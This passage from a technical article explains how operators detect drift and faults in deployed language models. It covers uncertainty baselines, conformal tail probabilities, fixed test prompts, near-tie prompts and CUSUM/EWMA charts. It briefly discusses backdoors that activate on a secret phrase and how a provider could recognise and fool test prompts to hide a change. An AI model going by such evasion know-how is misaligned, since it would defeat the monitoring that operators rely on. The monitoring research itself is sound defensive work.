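Neither pair of numbers describes the shape of the distribution. Entropy can't be negative, but a normal curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 puts 2.3 percent of scores below zero. It will usually also underestimate how often high scores occur. Storing every reference score avoids these errors and takes little space, because each response adds one number. Storing the time, model version, customer and response length as well lets the operator rebuild the profiles with different task types later.

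### The empirical tail probability

With the reference scores on file, a monitor can measure how unusual a new score is without assuming any particular distribution. The empirical tail probability is:

q = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high)/(reference size + 1)

If a task type has 199 reference scores and four of them are at least as high as the new one, q is 5/200, or 0.025. To detect unusually low uncertainty, the monitor counts the scores that are at least as low.

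The formula comes from ranking the new score among the m reference scores, highest first. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the m + 1 positions, so its chance of being in the top k is k/(m + 1). Since q is the new score's position divided by m + 1, it is at most 0.05 no more than 5 percent of the time. The added 1 counts the new score itself and keeps q above zero. The smallest possible q is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.005 with 199 reference scores. A threshold of 0.001 needs at least 999.

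The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the m + 1 scores is equally likely. This assumption is weaker than independence, but real traffic can still violate it, for example when usage drifts over time or one customer sends 500 near-identical requests in an hour.

Conformal methods use ranks in this way to guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate without assuming a distribution. The guarantee applies only to the population the reference scores came from, taken as a whole. With one reference for all traffic, the overall false-alarm rate could be 5 percent while the rate for stories, which are a fifth of the traffic, is 25 percent and the rate for everything else is zero. Conformal calibration by group uses a separate reference for each task type and keeps the rate to at most 5 percent in each.

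Even then, 5 percent is an average over all the reference samples the operator might have collected. At a threshold of 0.05, the true rate varies from one set of 199 scores to another, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. With 1,999 scores, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 percentage points.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, built a reference from individual tokens. They collected answers to test questions, used another language model to remove the wrong ones, and pooled the entropies of all the remaining tokens. F(x) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of x or less. The Calibrated Entropy Score of a new answer combines its mean and maximum entropy:

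CES = √(F(mean) × F(maximum))

For example, the five-token answer in the first section had a mean of 0.24 nats and a maximum of 0.80. If 85 percent of extraction tokens are at or below 0.24 and 97 percent are at or below 0.80, the answer's score is √(0.85 × 0.97), or 0.91. If the shares for story tokens are 40 and 60 percent, the same answer scores 0.49 against the story baseline.

The score may need a new threshold for each task, although Villani and colleagues claim that it is comparable across models and tasks without one. Their own proofs show that as a normal response gets longer, its mean entropy approaches the task's mean and its maximum approaches the highest value in the reference. The score therefore approaches the square root of the share of tokens with entropy below the task's mean, which varies by task. If that share were 85 percent for extraction and 60 percent for stories,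 long normal responses would score about 0.92 and 0.77. A monitor can correct for this by calculating the score for normal responses of each task type and converting new scores to q.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with up to 500 answers for each combination. In the median case, the score ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one in 65.3 percent of comparisons, versus 65.2 percent for mean entropy alone. Each comparison used answers from the same model to the same set of questions, so the results don't test a shared threshold. The study also used the same answers to build the reference and to test it.

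The theory behind the score assumes that a response's token entropies are independent draws from one distribution, wherever they fall in the response. The answers in these experiments were short, with medians between 4 and 15 tokens, and in 16 percent of them the correlation between neighbouring entropies was above 0.3 in absolute value. Longer responses pose a further problem because entropy can rise or fall steadily over their length.

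### Separate references for each token position

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* by comparing each part of a response with the same part of earlier responses. They monitored a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that was quantized (compressed) to 4 bits per parameter and tends to get stuck in repetitive loops.

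Every 32 tokens, the monitor scores the latest 64 tokens on their entropy, surprise, repetition and sudden changes in entropy. It calculates q from reference windows at a similar position and converts q into an amount to add to a running total. For instance, a q of 0.01 adds 1.69, while a q of 0.5 subtracts 0.58. If the total is below zero when a new window starts, it resets to zero. When the total reaches a threshold, the software returns to an earlier point in the response and regenerates the rest with different settings.

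On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using the monitor raised accuracy from 54.7 to 56.4 percent over three runs and used 5 percent more tokens. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, accuracy was 16.7 percent without the monitor and 16.6 percent with it.

The thresholds are more informative for baseline design than the accuracy. Ettifouri and colleagues rebuilt the references for each set and chose thresholds that would trigger on just under 5 percent of healthy solutions. The threshold was 11.4 for MATH-500 and 47.7 for Omni-MATH. With a q of 0.01 in every window, it would take 7 consecutive windows to reach the MATH-500 threshold and 29 to reach the Omni-MATH threshold. Most operators would classify both sets as "mathematics", so task types still need to be defined carefully even when references are position-specific.

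Part of the gap may also be chance. The MATH-500 threshold rests on only 3 alarms among 62 healthy solutions, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13.5 percent. Also, q lacks its usual guarantee here because consecutive windows share half their tokens and so are not exchangeable. Ettifouri and colleagues describe their threshold as an empirical setting with no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

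### How many reference scores are enough

The baseline is itself an estimate, so it adds error to every comparison. When a monitor compares the mean of n recent responses with the mean of m reference responses, the standard error of the difference is:

Standard error = SD × √(1/n + 1/m)

For a window of 80 stories with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error would be 0.022 if the baseline were exact. It is 0.032 with 80 reference stories and 0.023 with 800. Enlarging the reference beyond about ten times the window size therefore seems to bring little improvement.

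However, errors in the baseline persist, which the formula doesn't show. Each new window has a fresh random error, but the baseline's error is the same in every check until the operator replaces the baseline. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the window mean is more than three of its own standard errors, or 0.067, above the baseline. The table gives the chance of a false alarm when the baseline is one of its own standard errors too low. About one baseline in six is too low by at least this much.

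| Reference stories | Error in baseline | False alarms per check |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 0.13% |
| 8,000 | 0.002 | 0.19% |
| 800 | 0.007 | 0.36% |
| 80 | 0.022 | 2.3% |

With 80 reference stories, the formula widens the limit to 0.095, which brings the false-alarm rate averaged over all possible baselines back to 0.13 percent. But an operator has only one baseline, and if it is two standard errors too low, the rate is still 1.2 percent, about nine times the intended rate.

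Research on control charts, which factories use to monitor production, makes the same distinction. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) studied a CUSUM chart designed to run for an average of 100 observations between false alarms. Even with baselines estimated from 1,000 observations, the actual average varied substantially from one baseline to another. Adjusting the limit so that the overall average was 100 made short runs slightly more common, because a few very long runs had inflated the average.

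They proposed using the bootstrap to correct this. The software draws new samples from the reference data, with replacement, and estimates a baseline from each. It then treats the original data as the truth and measures how far the limit calculated from each resampled baseline falls short of the limit that baseline would need. Raising the real limit by enough to cover 90 percent of these shortfalls gives about a 90 percent chance that the chart will run for at least 100 observations, on average, before a false alarm. The higher limit also means that real changes take slightly longer to detect.

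The number of samples a baseline needs depends on the data. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) tested a chart for short production runs, with a target of 30 inspections before a false alarm. Baselines from 25 samples gave between about 24 and 31 inspections, and the article recommends at least 100 samples when the target is strict. But *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) found that counts with many zeros could need more than 5,000 samples. Customers who rely on repeated samples may face a similar problem, because semantic entropy is zero whenever all ten answers agree.

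Learning a whole distribution takes more data than learning a mean. Villani and colleagues use a bound under which log(2/δ)/(2ε²) responses are enough to estimate every point of the cumulative distribution to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes 738 responses. An error of that size is still too large for a threshold of 1 percent.

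A claim about false alarms therefore means little without the size of the reference sample. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) recommends that every guarantee also include the estimation method, the target and the probability of meeting that target.

### Testing the profile on held-out traffic

The operator should set aside a final week of normal traffic and calculate q for each response in it. In every task type, about 5 percent of the values should be 0.05 or lower. Among 400 code responses, that means about 20, and anything from 12 to 28 would be normal. If there are 45, either the profile is wrong or the type contains a group of requests that the reference period lacked. Repeating the count for each customer or language often shows which explanation is right.

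The test should also cover averages, because responses from the same day may resemble one another. The mean of 400 independent code responses has a standard error of 0.005. Suppose the daily means vary by 0.02, perhaps because a few customers send large batches. A limit based on 0.005 would often trigger alerts even though each response looks normal. The operator should then set the limit from the variation between days. The effective size of the reference set is also closer to the number of days than to the number of responses.

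### Task types with no history

A new task type has no reference scores, but related task types may have them. In the partial-pooling example, a programming language with no responses has a weight of zero, so its baseline is the mean for all code, 0.30, with an uncertainty of 0.05. For a window of 100 responses, the standard error is √(0.10²/100 + 0.05²), or 0.051, compared with 0.010 for a language with a long history. Monitoring can start immediately, but the smallest change it can detect is about five times as large as for the language with a long history.

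Regression can also provide a starting point for a new task. One surgeon in Wittenberg's data has records only from mid-1997, long after the reference period, but the hospital could still monitor that surgeon's operations because the formula predicts risk from the patient's characteristics. Similarly, a regression on language and input length can make a rough prediction for a new task, though the prediction is less justified the more the task differs from those in the reference period.

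*Debate*, an article on methods for monitoring surgery, also allows a hospital to take its risk model from published research or an earlier study. For a language model, published entropies are a poor substitute for the operator's own data, since even the ranking of tasks by entropy differs between models. A better option is to run several hundred sample requests through the deployed model before launching the new feature.

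### When the reference period contains the fault

Checking for incidents removes only the faults that somebody noticed, so a profile may include some faulty responses. A small number of these does limited harm to detection if the fault later spreads. Suppose a fault added 0.10 to the scores of 10 percent of extractions in the reference period. The baseline mean is then 0.11 instead of 0.10, and the standard deviation is 0.058 instead of 0.05. If the fault later affects every extraction, the mean of a 200-response window will be about 22 standard errors above the baseline, compared with 28 if the baseline were clean. But if the fault continues to affect 10 percent of responses, the monitor won't detect it, because the baseline already includes it.

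To test contamination, Villani and colleagues replaced up to half of their reference tokens with tokens from wrong answers, and the proportion of correct rankings stayed at 65.3 percent. This is limited evidence that a monitor would tolerate contamination, because they used the same reference for every answer, and a distorted reference can leave the order of the answers almost unchanged. An alarm also depends on the level of the score. If 10 percent of reference scores are faulty and high, a new score with a true tail probability of 0.05 could receive a q of about 0.145, and a threshold of 0.05 would miss it.

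The operator can look for a fault that began or ended within the reference period by comparing the first half with the second. This comparison won't reveal a fault that was present throughout, so the operator also needs evidence from outside the profile, such as a human review of sampled responses or scores from an earlier version of the model on the same requests.

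## Removing task variation with fixed test prompts

A monitor can also remove task variation by holding the task constant. The operator or customer sends the model the same request, known as a fixed test prompt, at regular intervals and compares the latest responses with earlier ones. This requires no task types, classifier or regression.

A model's output distribution depends on the request, its settings, the model and the serving system. The serving system includes the hardware and software that run the model, any hidden instructions the provider adds, and any rule that sends some requests to a different model. If the request and settings stay the same and the distribution shifts permanently, the cause must be in the model or the serving system. The shift has to last because identical requests return slightly different log-probabilities even when nobody has changed anything. For the same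 reason, a monitor compares sets of responses instead of single responses.

Repeating one request also reduces the number of responses needed. Suppose extraction scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across different requests, as in the three-task example, but only 0.02 across repetitions of the same request. The mean of 32 repetitions is then as precise as the mean of 200 ordinary extractions, but the repetitions test the model on only one input.

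### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of complete answers. The test takes one set of answers from an endpoint and another from a reference, which can be the same endpoint at an earlier date. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. It should be close to zero if the model has not changed. If answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average and answers from different sets match at 10, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 20, or 4.

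The test used 25 prompts, each with an instruction to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the median detection rate was 77.4 percent across models that were quantized or carried a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies generated text). The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although none of the prompts involved code. This suggests that a test prompt doesn't have to resemble the task a change was meant to affect.

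In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference, and found that 11 differed from it. Sample answers from one provider, Perplexity, suggested a distribution with lower entropy than the original model's. But a difference doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. On a set of coding problems, the size of the difference explained only 39 percent of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints.

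Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had less success with the same method. For quantized versions of smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20 percent and was usually near 5 percent, the rate expected by chance from a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model, and concluded that differences in inference software can produce false results. This is a serious problem for someone trying to prove that a provider has substituted a model, but it matters less to someone comparing an endpoint with its own past, because a change of inference software is one of the things they want to detect.

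### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", request one token of output instead of a whole answer, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The random choice of output token doesn't affect the result, because the method uses only the probabilities.

The test compares two sets of N responses in four steps:

1. List every token that appears in any of the responses. If a token is missing from one response because it wasn't among the most likely, give it the lowest log-probability in that response.
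2. Calculate each token's average log-probability in each set.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the statistic S.
4. Shuffle all 2N responses, split them at random into two new sets of N, and recalculate S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original.

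The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, dividing the responses into earlier and later ones is arbitrary, so a random division should often produce an S just as large.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the earlier set and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the later one. Their log-probabilities change by 0.15, 0.41 and 0, so S is 0.19. S can also detect changes that don't affect entropy. If the first two tokens swapped probabilities, the entropy would still be 0.80 nats, but S would be 0.84.

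One token can be enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which affects its responses even to unrelated prompts. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, from about 1.5 to 33 tokens long, and the longest performed only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

### How small a change the tests can detect

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that creates 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are fine-tuned on real conversations for 1 to 512 steps. Others have random noise added to their weights or a fraction of their weights removed. The benchmark covered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, giving 290 altered versions in total.

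They compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a small accuracy test of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. Each comparison used ten responses per prompt from each side. The AUC is the probability that a method's statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
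|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. Log-probability tracking was better at detecting the smallest changes, with an AUC of at least 0.9 when only about one weight in a thousand was missing, the smallest fraction tested. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when one weight in 16 was missing, and model equality testing only when half were.

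All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights only about as much as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and hourly sampling. One "x" request per hour costs $0.14 a year, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. Collecting ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which would raise the yearly cost of one request per hour from $0.14 to about $1.70.

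### The field study and its alarm rule

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the prompt every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. At each check, they calculated S from two adjacent windows of 24 responses, comparing the latest day with the day before. They also kept a running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 values. They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean.

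An S of 1.0 is a large shift, meaning that the average token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give a much smaller S. The field rule therefore probably misses many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

Chauvin and colleagues chose the absolute limit to filter out small shifts and the relative limit to avoid false alarms on endpoints with noisy log-probabilities. Several features of the data explain why three standard deviations would have been too low:

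- **The number of checks.** The study covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly checks. Even if S followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would give about 500 false alarms.
- **The shape of the distribution.** S is an average of absolute differences, so it can't be negative, and high values are likely to be more common than a normal distribution predicts.
- **Overlapping data.** The two windows contain 48 responses, and 47 of them are still there an hour later. The 100 values behind the running standard deviation therefore contain only about three comparisons with no responses in common. A standard deviation based on so little independent data can easily be too small.

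If S were normally distributed and its standard deviation well estimated, a threshold of 12 standard deviations would be far too cautious. It is better understood as a practical setting with an unknown false-alarm rate.

The rule also takes time to respond, because changed responses enter the later window one at a time. If S would reach 2.0 once they filled that window, it would pass 1.0 after about 12 hours. The running mean and standard deviation should come from values recorded before S starts to rise. Otherwise, the rise would inflate the standard deviation, and from the fourth hour onwards S would be less than 12 standard deviations above the mean.

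The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from 7 providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three involved open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability because the weights are public.

No provider confirmed any of the cases. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

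Without confirmation, the study can't show how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes it missed. OpenAI's result could mean that its models were stable or that its changes were too small for the rule to detect. Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, which suggests that the alarms weren't all noise. But a real change can still be trivial. In one case on the provider Chutes, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer.

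### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Many APIs return no log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these APIs that uses only the first token of the answer. The method relies on "border inputs", which are prompts that leave the model's two most likely tokens almost exactly tied.

Near-ties magnify small changes when the temperature is low. If the logit of the leading token exceeds that of its rival by g, and other tokens are negligible, the leader's probability at temperature T is:

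p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and a small update gives one of them a lead of 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, which would take tens of thousands of answers to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50 to 88 percent. A prompt on which one token leads by 2 is useless at this lower temperature, because that token's probability is almost exactly 100 percent before and after the update.

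The signal-to-noise ratio compares the effect of a change with the random variation between answers. For two tokens, its square is p(1 − p)d²/T² per answer, where p is the probability of one token, d is the change in its logit lead over the other, and T is the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if the tokens are tied, because p(1 − p) stays at 1/4. If one token has a clear lead, the ratio falls to zero, because p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows.

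Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations between runs make near-ties common. To find them, the software sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three attempts produce both 75 percent of the time.

The monitor then collects 50 reference answers for each of five near-tie prompts, and three new answers per prompt at each check. It compares them using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's share of the reference answers and its share of the new answers. If the reference answers are split evenly between two tokens and all three new answers are the same one of these, the distance is 0.5. This happens by chance 25 percent of the time for one prompt, but only about once in a thousand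 checks for all five together.

On nine models from an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to a temperature of zero, reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's changelog publicly confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The changelog may also explain two other cases, which involved the same DeepSeek model at different providers.

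Eight changes in 23 days is equivalent to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The near-tie method may have detected smaller changes or produced more false alarms, but the two studies covered different endpoints and periods, so the difference in rates isn't enough to show whether it did either.

The 53 endpoints came from a list of 93, and the others had no near-ties among the prompts tried. A separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints found at least one near-tie on 78 percent of them. Two endpoints failed because they did not return the model's reasoning, so the customer never received the first generated token. This could exclude many of the leading proprietary models. A prompt that produces a near-tie on one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to produce one on a different model, so the customer has to repeat the search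 after every major change.

### Asking for an arbitrary choice

Another text-only method asks the model to pick a number, letter or colour from a list. Models have consistent preferences among such options, and these differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five of these prompts to check relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. They compared 50 answers per prompt from the relay with 1,000 from a trusted endpoint. For the four models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5 percent of decisions were correct, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

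Replacing one model with another is a much larger change than a step of fine-tuning, so these results aren't comparable with those from TinyChange. Identifying a model among many is also harder. Brückner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested whether one-token answers from 165 models could verify a model's identity. With about 120 requests, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions were both 10.6 percent. That may be acceptable for a single audit, but an hourly monitor with the same false-alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a day.

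Miao and colleagues also changed the configuration but not the model. The test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99 percent of the time under instructions such as answering in lowercase. These are false alarms for someone checking only the model's identity, but a monitor of the whole system should detect a new system prompt. The test also missed some larger changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash each passed every audit under at least one of them.

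### What fixed prompts miss

A fixed prompt gives no information about changes in users' requests. If customers start sending harder problems, jailbreaks or requests in a new language, the responses to the fixed prompt stay the same, while the uncertainty of live traffic may change greatly. To detect unusual requests, an operator still needs baseline profiles for live traffic.

Fixed prompts can also miss faults that affect only some requests. A backdoor might activate only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and a memory fault might affect only long documents. A test that examines only the first token can't detect a fault that begins later in the response. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which could leave the first token unchanged. They consider such changes rare.

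Even a fault that affects requests at random is harder to detect if it affects only a few. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, a window of 24 responses would contain about four faulty ones. If the fault shifted their log-probabilities by 2.0 on average, the window's averages would shift by only 0.32, well below the field study's limit of 1.0.

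More varied prompts and longer answers would cover more of these faults. An operator could freeze 20 real customer requests from each of three task types and calculate the usual uncertainty scores for the responses. This would test the model on the work customers send, but it would cost far more than $0.14. At 200 tokens per response and the same GPT-4.1 prices, the output would cost about $1,260 a year for hourly checks, or $53 for daily ones.

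A provider that wants to hide a change can also recognize the test prompt. The letter "x" arriving every hour is easy to identify, and the provider could answer it from a stored copy or send it to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that storing responses to every possible prompt would take too much memory, and that getting caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Miao and colleagues leave selective recognition of test prompts to future work. Customers can make recognition harder by rotating through many prompts, but they need to collect reference responses for each one before the change.

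## Comparing recent output with the baseline over a rolling window

Most faults change each uncertainty score by much less than the scores normally vary, so a monitor has to combine the scores of many responses to detect them. It usually does this with a rolling window, which holds the most recent responses and drops the oldest when a new one arrives.

### The basic statistic

The monitor first turns each score into a standardized score, z, by subtracting the baseline mean for its task type and dividing by the baseline standard deviation. In the three-task example, an extraction that scores 0.15 and a story that scores 1.20 both have a z of 1, so one window can hold every task type. For the last n responses, the basic statistic is:

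Z = √n × (mean of the n standardized scores)

While nothing has changed, Z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for any n, provided that the baseline is accurate and the responses are independent. If every score rises by d standard deviations, the expected value of Z becomes d√n, which reaches a limit h when:

n = (h/d)²

With a limit of 3, the expected value of Z reaches the limit after 9 responses for a shift of 1 standard deviation, 36 for a shift of 0.5, and 225 for a shift of 0.2. With windows of these sizes, the chance of an alarm at any one check is only 50 percent, because Z is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 requires a window of 369 responses.

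The same arithmetic limits what a monitor can detect in one conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated the smallest fall in accuracy that a 20-turn window could detect 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. From a starting accuracy of 80 percent, that fall was 24 percentage points for a single conversation, 10 points when the same 20 turns were pooled from six conversations, and 5 points when they were pooled from 18.

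Pooling task types helps only if the fault affects most of them. If story scores shift by 0.5 standard deviations and stories are a fifth of the traffic, the overall average shifts by only 0.1, and a pooled window needs 900 responses to detect it. A window for stories alone needs 36 stories, which arrive within about 180 responses. A monitor should run a window for each task type as well as the pooled one.

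### Short and long windows

Just after a change, most of the window still consists of older responses. Once j changed responses have arrived, the expected value of Z is dj/√n. The table shows how many changed responses it takes for this to reach 3:

| Shift | Window of 25 | Window of 100 | Window of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 8 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 SD | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 SD | Never | 60 | 120 |
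| 0.2 SD | Never | Never | 300 |

"Never" means that the expected value of Z stays below 3 even when the whole window has changed, although Z may still exceed 3 by chance. Short windows react sooner to large shifts because each new response makes up more of the average, while long windows are better for detecting small shifts because they average out more of the ordinary variation.

An operator who doesn't know what size of fault to expect can run all three windows side by side. This creates more opportunities for false alarms, as does checking a window after every response. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a rolling-window comparison at the 5 percent level in systems where one language model grades another's output. When repeated after every observation, the comparison raised false alarms on 75 percent of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67 percent in another. The limit h therefore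 has to allow for the number of checks.

### One odd response, a burst or a lasting shift

Averages often miss isolated failures. A single response 8 standard deviations above its baseline adds only 8/√400, or 0.4, to the Z of a 400-response window. To catch such a response, the monitor should track the highest standardized score in the window or check each response's tail probability q as it arrives.

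If a fault causes occasional extreme scores, counting them works better than averaging all the scores. Suppose the fault affects 3 percent of responses and adds 3 standard deviations to each of their scores. The mean rises by 0.09 standard deviations, so the expected Z in a 400-response window is only 1.8. Suppose the monitor instead counts responses with a q of 0.01 or less, and every faulty response falls in that range. The count is normally about 4 in 400, with a standard deviation of 2. The fault raises it to about 16, which is six standard deviations above normal.

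A short window is better for detecting a brief burst. If an overloaded server raises 20 consecutive scores by 2 standard deviations, Z reaches 8 in a window of 25 but only 2 in a window of 400. The burst soon leaves the short window, so the monitor has to record the alarm, not just display the current value.

A small, lasting shift is the hardest of these to time, because the best window length depends on the size of the shift. The exponentially weighted moving average and CUSUM avoid a sharp cut-off between included and excluded responses.

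### The exponentially weighted moving average

In a plain window, each response has full weight until it drops out. Z can therefore jump when an old extreme score leaves, even if the newest responses are ordinary. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) reduces the weight of each response gradually:

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

The average starts at zero, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, the latest score has a weight of 20 percent, the one before it 16 percent and the one before that 12.8 percent. Lucas and Saccucci, in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit Roberts with introducing the method in 1959 and showing by simulation that it is useful for detecting small shifts.

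In normal operation, the standard deviation of E settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)). For a λ of 0.2 this is 0.33, so a limit of three standard deviations is 1.0. A plain average of (2 − λ)/λ responses has the same standard deviation, so a λ of 0.2 corresponds to a window of 9 responses and a λ of 0.01 to a window of 199. To track E, the monitor has to store only one number per task type.

### CUSUM by hand

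CUSUM keeps one running total for rises and another for falls:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

The allowance k makes the totals drift back towards zero in normal operation, and the monitor raises an alarm when either total exceeds h. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) describes half a standard deviation as a frequent choice for k and four standard deviations as a common choice for h.

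The best allowance, k, is half the shift the operator wants to detect, so an operator looking for a shift of 0.2 would set k at 0.1. For normally distributed scores, the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score z is with and without a shift of d, is d(z − d/2). Dividing by the constant d leaves z − d/2, so each response adds to the total in proportion to its evidence for a shift.

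The next table shows both methods applied to ten extraction scores. The baseline has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scores are higher from the fifth response onwards. EWMA uses a λ of 0.2, and CUSUM uses a k of 0.5 and an h of 4.

| Response | Score | z | EWMA | C⁺ | C⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.2 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | −0.6 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.1 |
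| 4 | 0.11 | 0.2 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 4.4 | 0 |

No single score is two standard deviations above the baseline, but C⁺ passes 4 at the tenth response. The EWMA is just below its limit of 1.0. The basic statistic for all ten responses is 2.3, because the first four scores are lower than the other six and bring it down.

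CUSUM avoids this dilution because, as Xu and colleagues point out, its total equals the largest sum over all possible starting points. Here the largest sum begins at the fifth response, so CUSUM in effect uses a window of six. The starting point is also an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the last reset to zero, which marks this starting point, to locate where an attacker's text begins in a prompt.

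That method sets k at zero, which works because a prompt is short. On an endless stream, a total with no allowance would eventually exceed any limit even if nothing had changed. A single z of 6 adds 5.5 to the total and triggers an alarm on its own, so an operator who wants to detect only lasting shifts can cap each z at, say, 3.

Zamzmi and colleagues compared CUSUM with daily averages in a simulated hospital that processed 100 CT images a day for 60 days. Up to 1 percent of the images had the wrong orientation for the first 30 days, and 3 to 5 percent did after that. CUSUM flagged the change after two days. A chart of daily averages with limits at three standard deviations raised only one alarm, on day 37. But when applied to individual images, limits at three standard deviations classified 91 percent correctly. In another test, CUSUM raised several false alarms before the first children's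 X-rays appeared among the adult ones.

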